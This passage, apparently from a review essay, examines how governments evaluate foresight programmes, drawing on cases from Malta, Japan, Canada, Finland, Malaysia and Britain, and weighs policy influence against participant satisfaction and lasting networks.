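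The second reading seems better supported. Civil servants said the main report arrived too late to affect the government's research bill, and that they saw the report as party-political. Officials were preparing the bill and a national innovation strategy during the foresight programme, so all three could have drawn on ideas that were already popular. Participants may have passed on some ideas before the report appeared, but policy moving in the same direction doesn't establish that they did.

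One of Malta's foresight projects had five measures of success, set in advance, including changes to the text of the National Development Plan and new partnerships between government and business. A later analysis concluded that the project had met its objectives. Setting the measures in advance makes it harder to claim credit for whatever happens, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Malta was changing its institutions anyway as it prepared to join the European Union.

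Hardly anyone has checked whether foresight programmes forecast accurately. Japan, which has surveyed experts about future technologies since 1971, is an exception. Cassingena Harper reports that 60–70% of the topics in these surveys came about in one way or another, with better results in health and the environment than in transport and energy. This figure doesn't measure calibration, because a panel can score well by choosing easy topics and "one way or another" allows lenient scoring. The surveys also influenced national science plans, so the government may have helped some of the forecasts come true.

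Cassingena Harper concludes that evaluations give some support for using foresight to set priorities, build common visions and make decisions more robust, but that none has conclusively shown ultimate effects, such as better national performance in innovation.

*Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies* (Cox, Swift and Rhisiart, 2015), written for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, draws on a literature review and interviews with 15 people with experience of foresight, including researchers and commissioners. It found little evidence from the people meant to use the results in policy. Foresight appeared to influence how governments made policy more than which policies they chose. The paper still lists 17 factors that help foresight to influence policy, such as a clear question and a client on the research team. The advice is sensible, but much of it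 comes from people who run or commission foresight, and testing it would require a comparison with projects that had these features and failed.

### National foresight systems

Some governments now try to build lasting foresight systems instead of relying on single projects. The Government Office for Science's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) draws on case studies of eight countries, including Finland, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States. It recommends a foresight unit close to the centre of government, skilled staff in departments, support from senior people and a role for parliament. No country had every feature, and evidence of impact was limited.

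The School of International Futures (2021), a British organisation that advises governments on foresight, gave Canada and Finland the top score for impact in its case studies. Finland has tied foresight to its political calendar. The government produces a report on the future, and a permanent parliamentary committee uses it to signal priorities for the next term. Canada's central unit, Policy Horizons Canada, has survived several changes of government. It measures its influence through feedback from its steering committee and users, and by how much work departments request. Repeated requests are better evidence of influence than praise, because officials rarely spend time on something they find useless, though they can find a briefing useful without changing their policy.

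A foresight programme can also lose support quickly. Canada's health department set up a foresight unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009. Malaysia's prime minister launched a national vision for 2050 in 2017, and a new government ended it the following year. But a separate study of 2050, published by the country's Academy of Sciences in 2017, became the basis of a national science policy for 2021 to 2030. Havas and colleagues argue that political support for foresight should be both strong and distant, since ministers can get officials to pay attention but can also make the results look partisan. The Malaysian cases fit this advice, although two studies aren't enough to confirm it.

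Many governments had identified pandemics as a key issue before Covid-19 but failed to act on this or sustain their attention to it, according to the Government Office for Science. Britain lost lessons from its exercises in the same way. The OECD has found a similar gap between foresight and policy across many countries. The Sustainable Governance Indicators' *United Kingdom* assessment ranks Britain sixth internationally for what it calls sensemaking, but describes connecting foresight to regular government decisions as a challenge.

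ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026) summarises an article on the conditions under which governments can treat foresight as legitimate evidence. According to the article, robustness is one of these conditions, but foresight is harder to rely on because it focuses on uncertainty and the long term. This work may help foresight teams persuade officials to consider their findings, but officials can accept a scenario as evidence and still give it too much or too little weight.

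### Satisfied participants and lasting networks

Critics complain, with some justification, that evaluations of foresight mostly record whether people liked it. In Sweden, nearly everyone who took part enjoyed it and considered it a great learning experience, but the evaluators found little effect on political decisions. Policy Horizons Canada relies partly on its users' opinions for evaluation, and the LSE team's survey asked respondents to rate effects that many of them could not have observed. BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation* notes that governments have mainly evaluated whether foresight was efficient and accountable, although they increasingly want to know whether it influenced decisions and policymakers' awareness.

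Defenders of foresight programmes reply that critics are looking for the wrong results. They argue that a programme gives people from different departments a common language and the confidence to phone each other, and that this matters more than any report. In the Hungarian evaluation, the 62 survey respondents rated longer-term thinking and more work across disciplines as the programme's most important effects. They thought it had done much less to redirect research in industry or the public sector, which was one of its original aims.

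The handheld diagnostic device is good evidence for the defenders. A senior government scientist said that the plant specialists wouldn't have thought of it without spending time with experts on animal and human disease. The claim is specific, describes how the contact led to the idea, and concerns a funded project. It is still one person's recollection, but an evaluator could check it against dated proposals and ask whether the groups had worked together before.

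Many networks probably don't last that long. Academics told the LSE team that they had lost touch as projects went on, and some never learned what had become of their work. Havas and colleagues say that little is known about whether participants stay in contact, and that whether networks survive seems to depend heavily on later funding. Dunleavy and colleagues recommended spending 30–40% of a project's budget on follow-up work. Before a project, a foresight team could ask participants whom they would call about a given problem, then ask again a year after the project ends and look for joint projects between the new contacts.

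Havas and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider it unrealistic to isolate the effect of a foresight process on one person's views. This is true of a two-year process with no baseline. For a single workshop within that process, researchers could measure the average effect on a group by using people on a waiting list as a comparison group and running two short surveys, even if they couldn't tell what changed any one person's mind.

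A shared language has a further risk, because people who agree can all be wrong. Foresight4Food (2026), in a guide with an emphasis on African contexts, advises evaluators to put learning and institutional influence ahead of predictive accuracy. This makes sense for a programme that helps farmers and officials plan together, but it is riskier for AI, where a programme could leave every department believing that systems will improve slowly, and so delay safeguards needed now. An evaluator who counted new contacts, common terms and joint plans would rate that programme a success.
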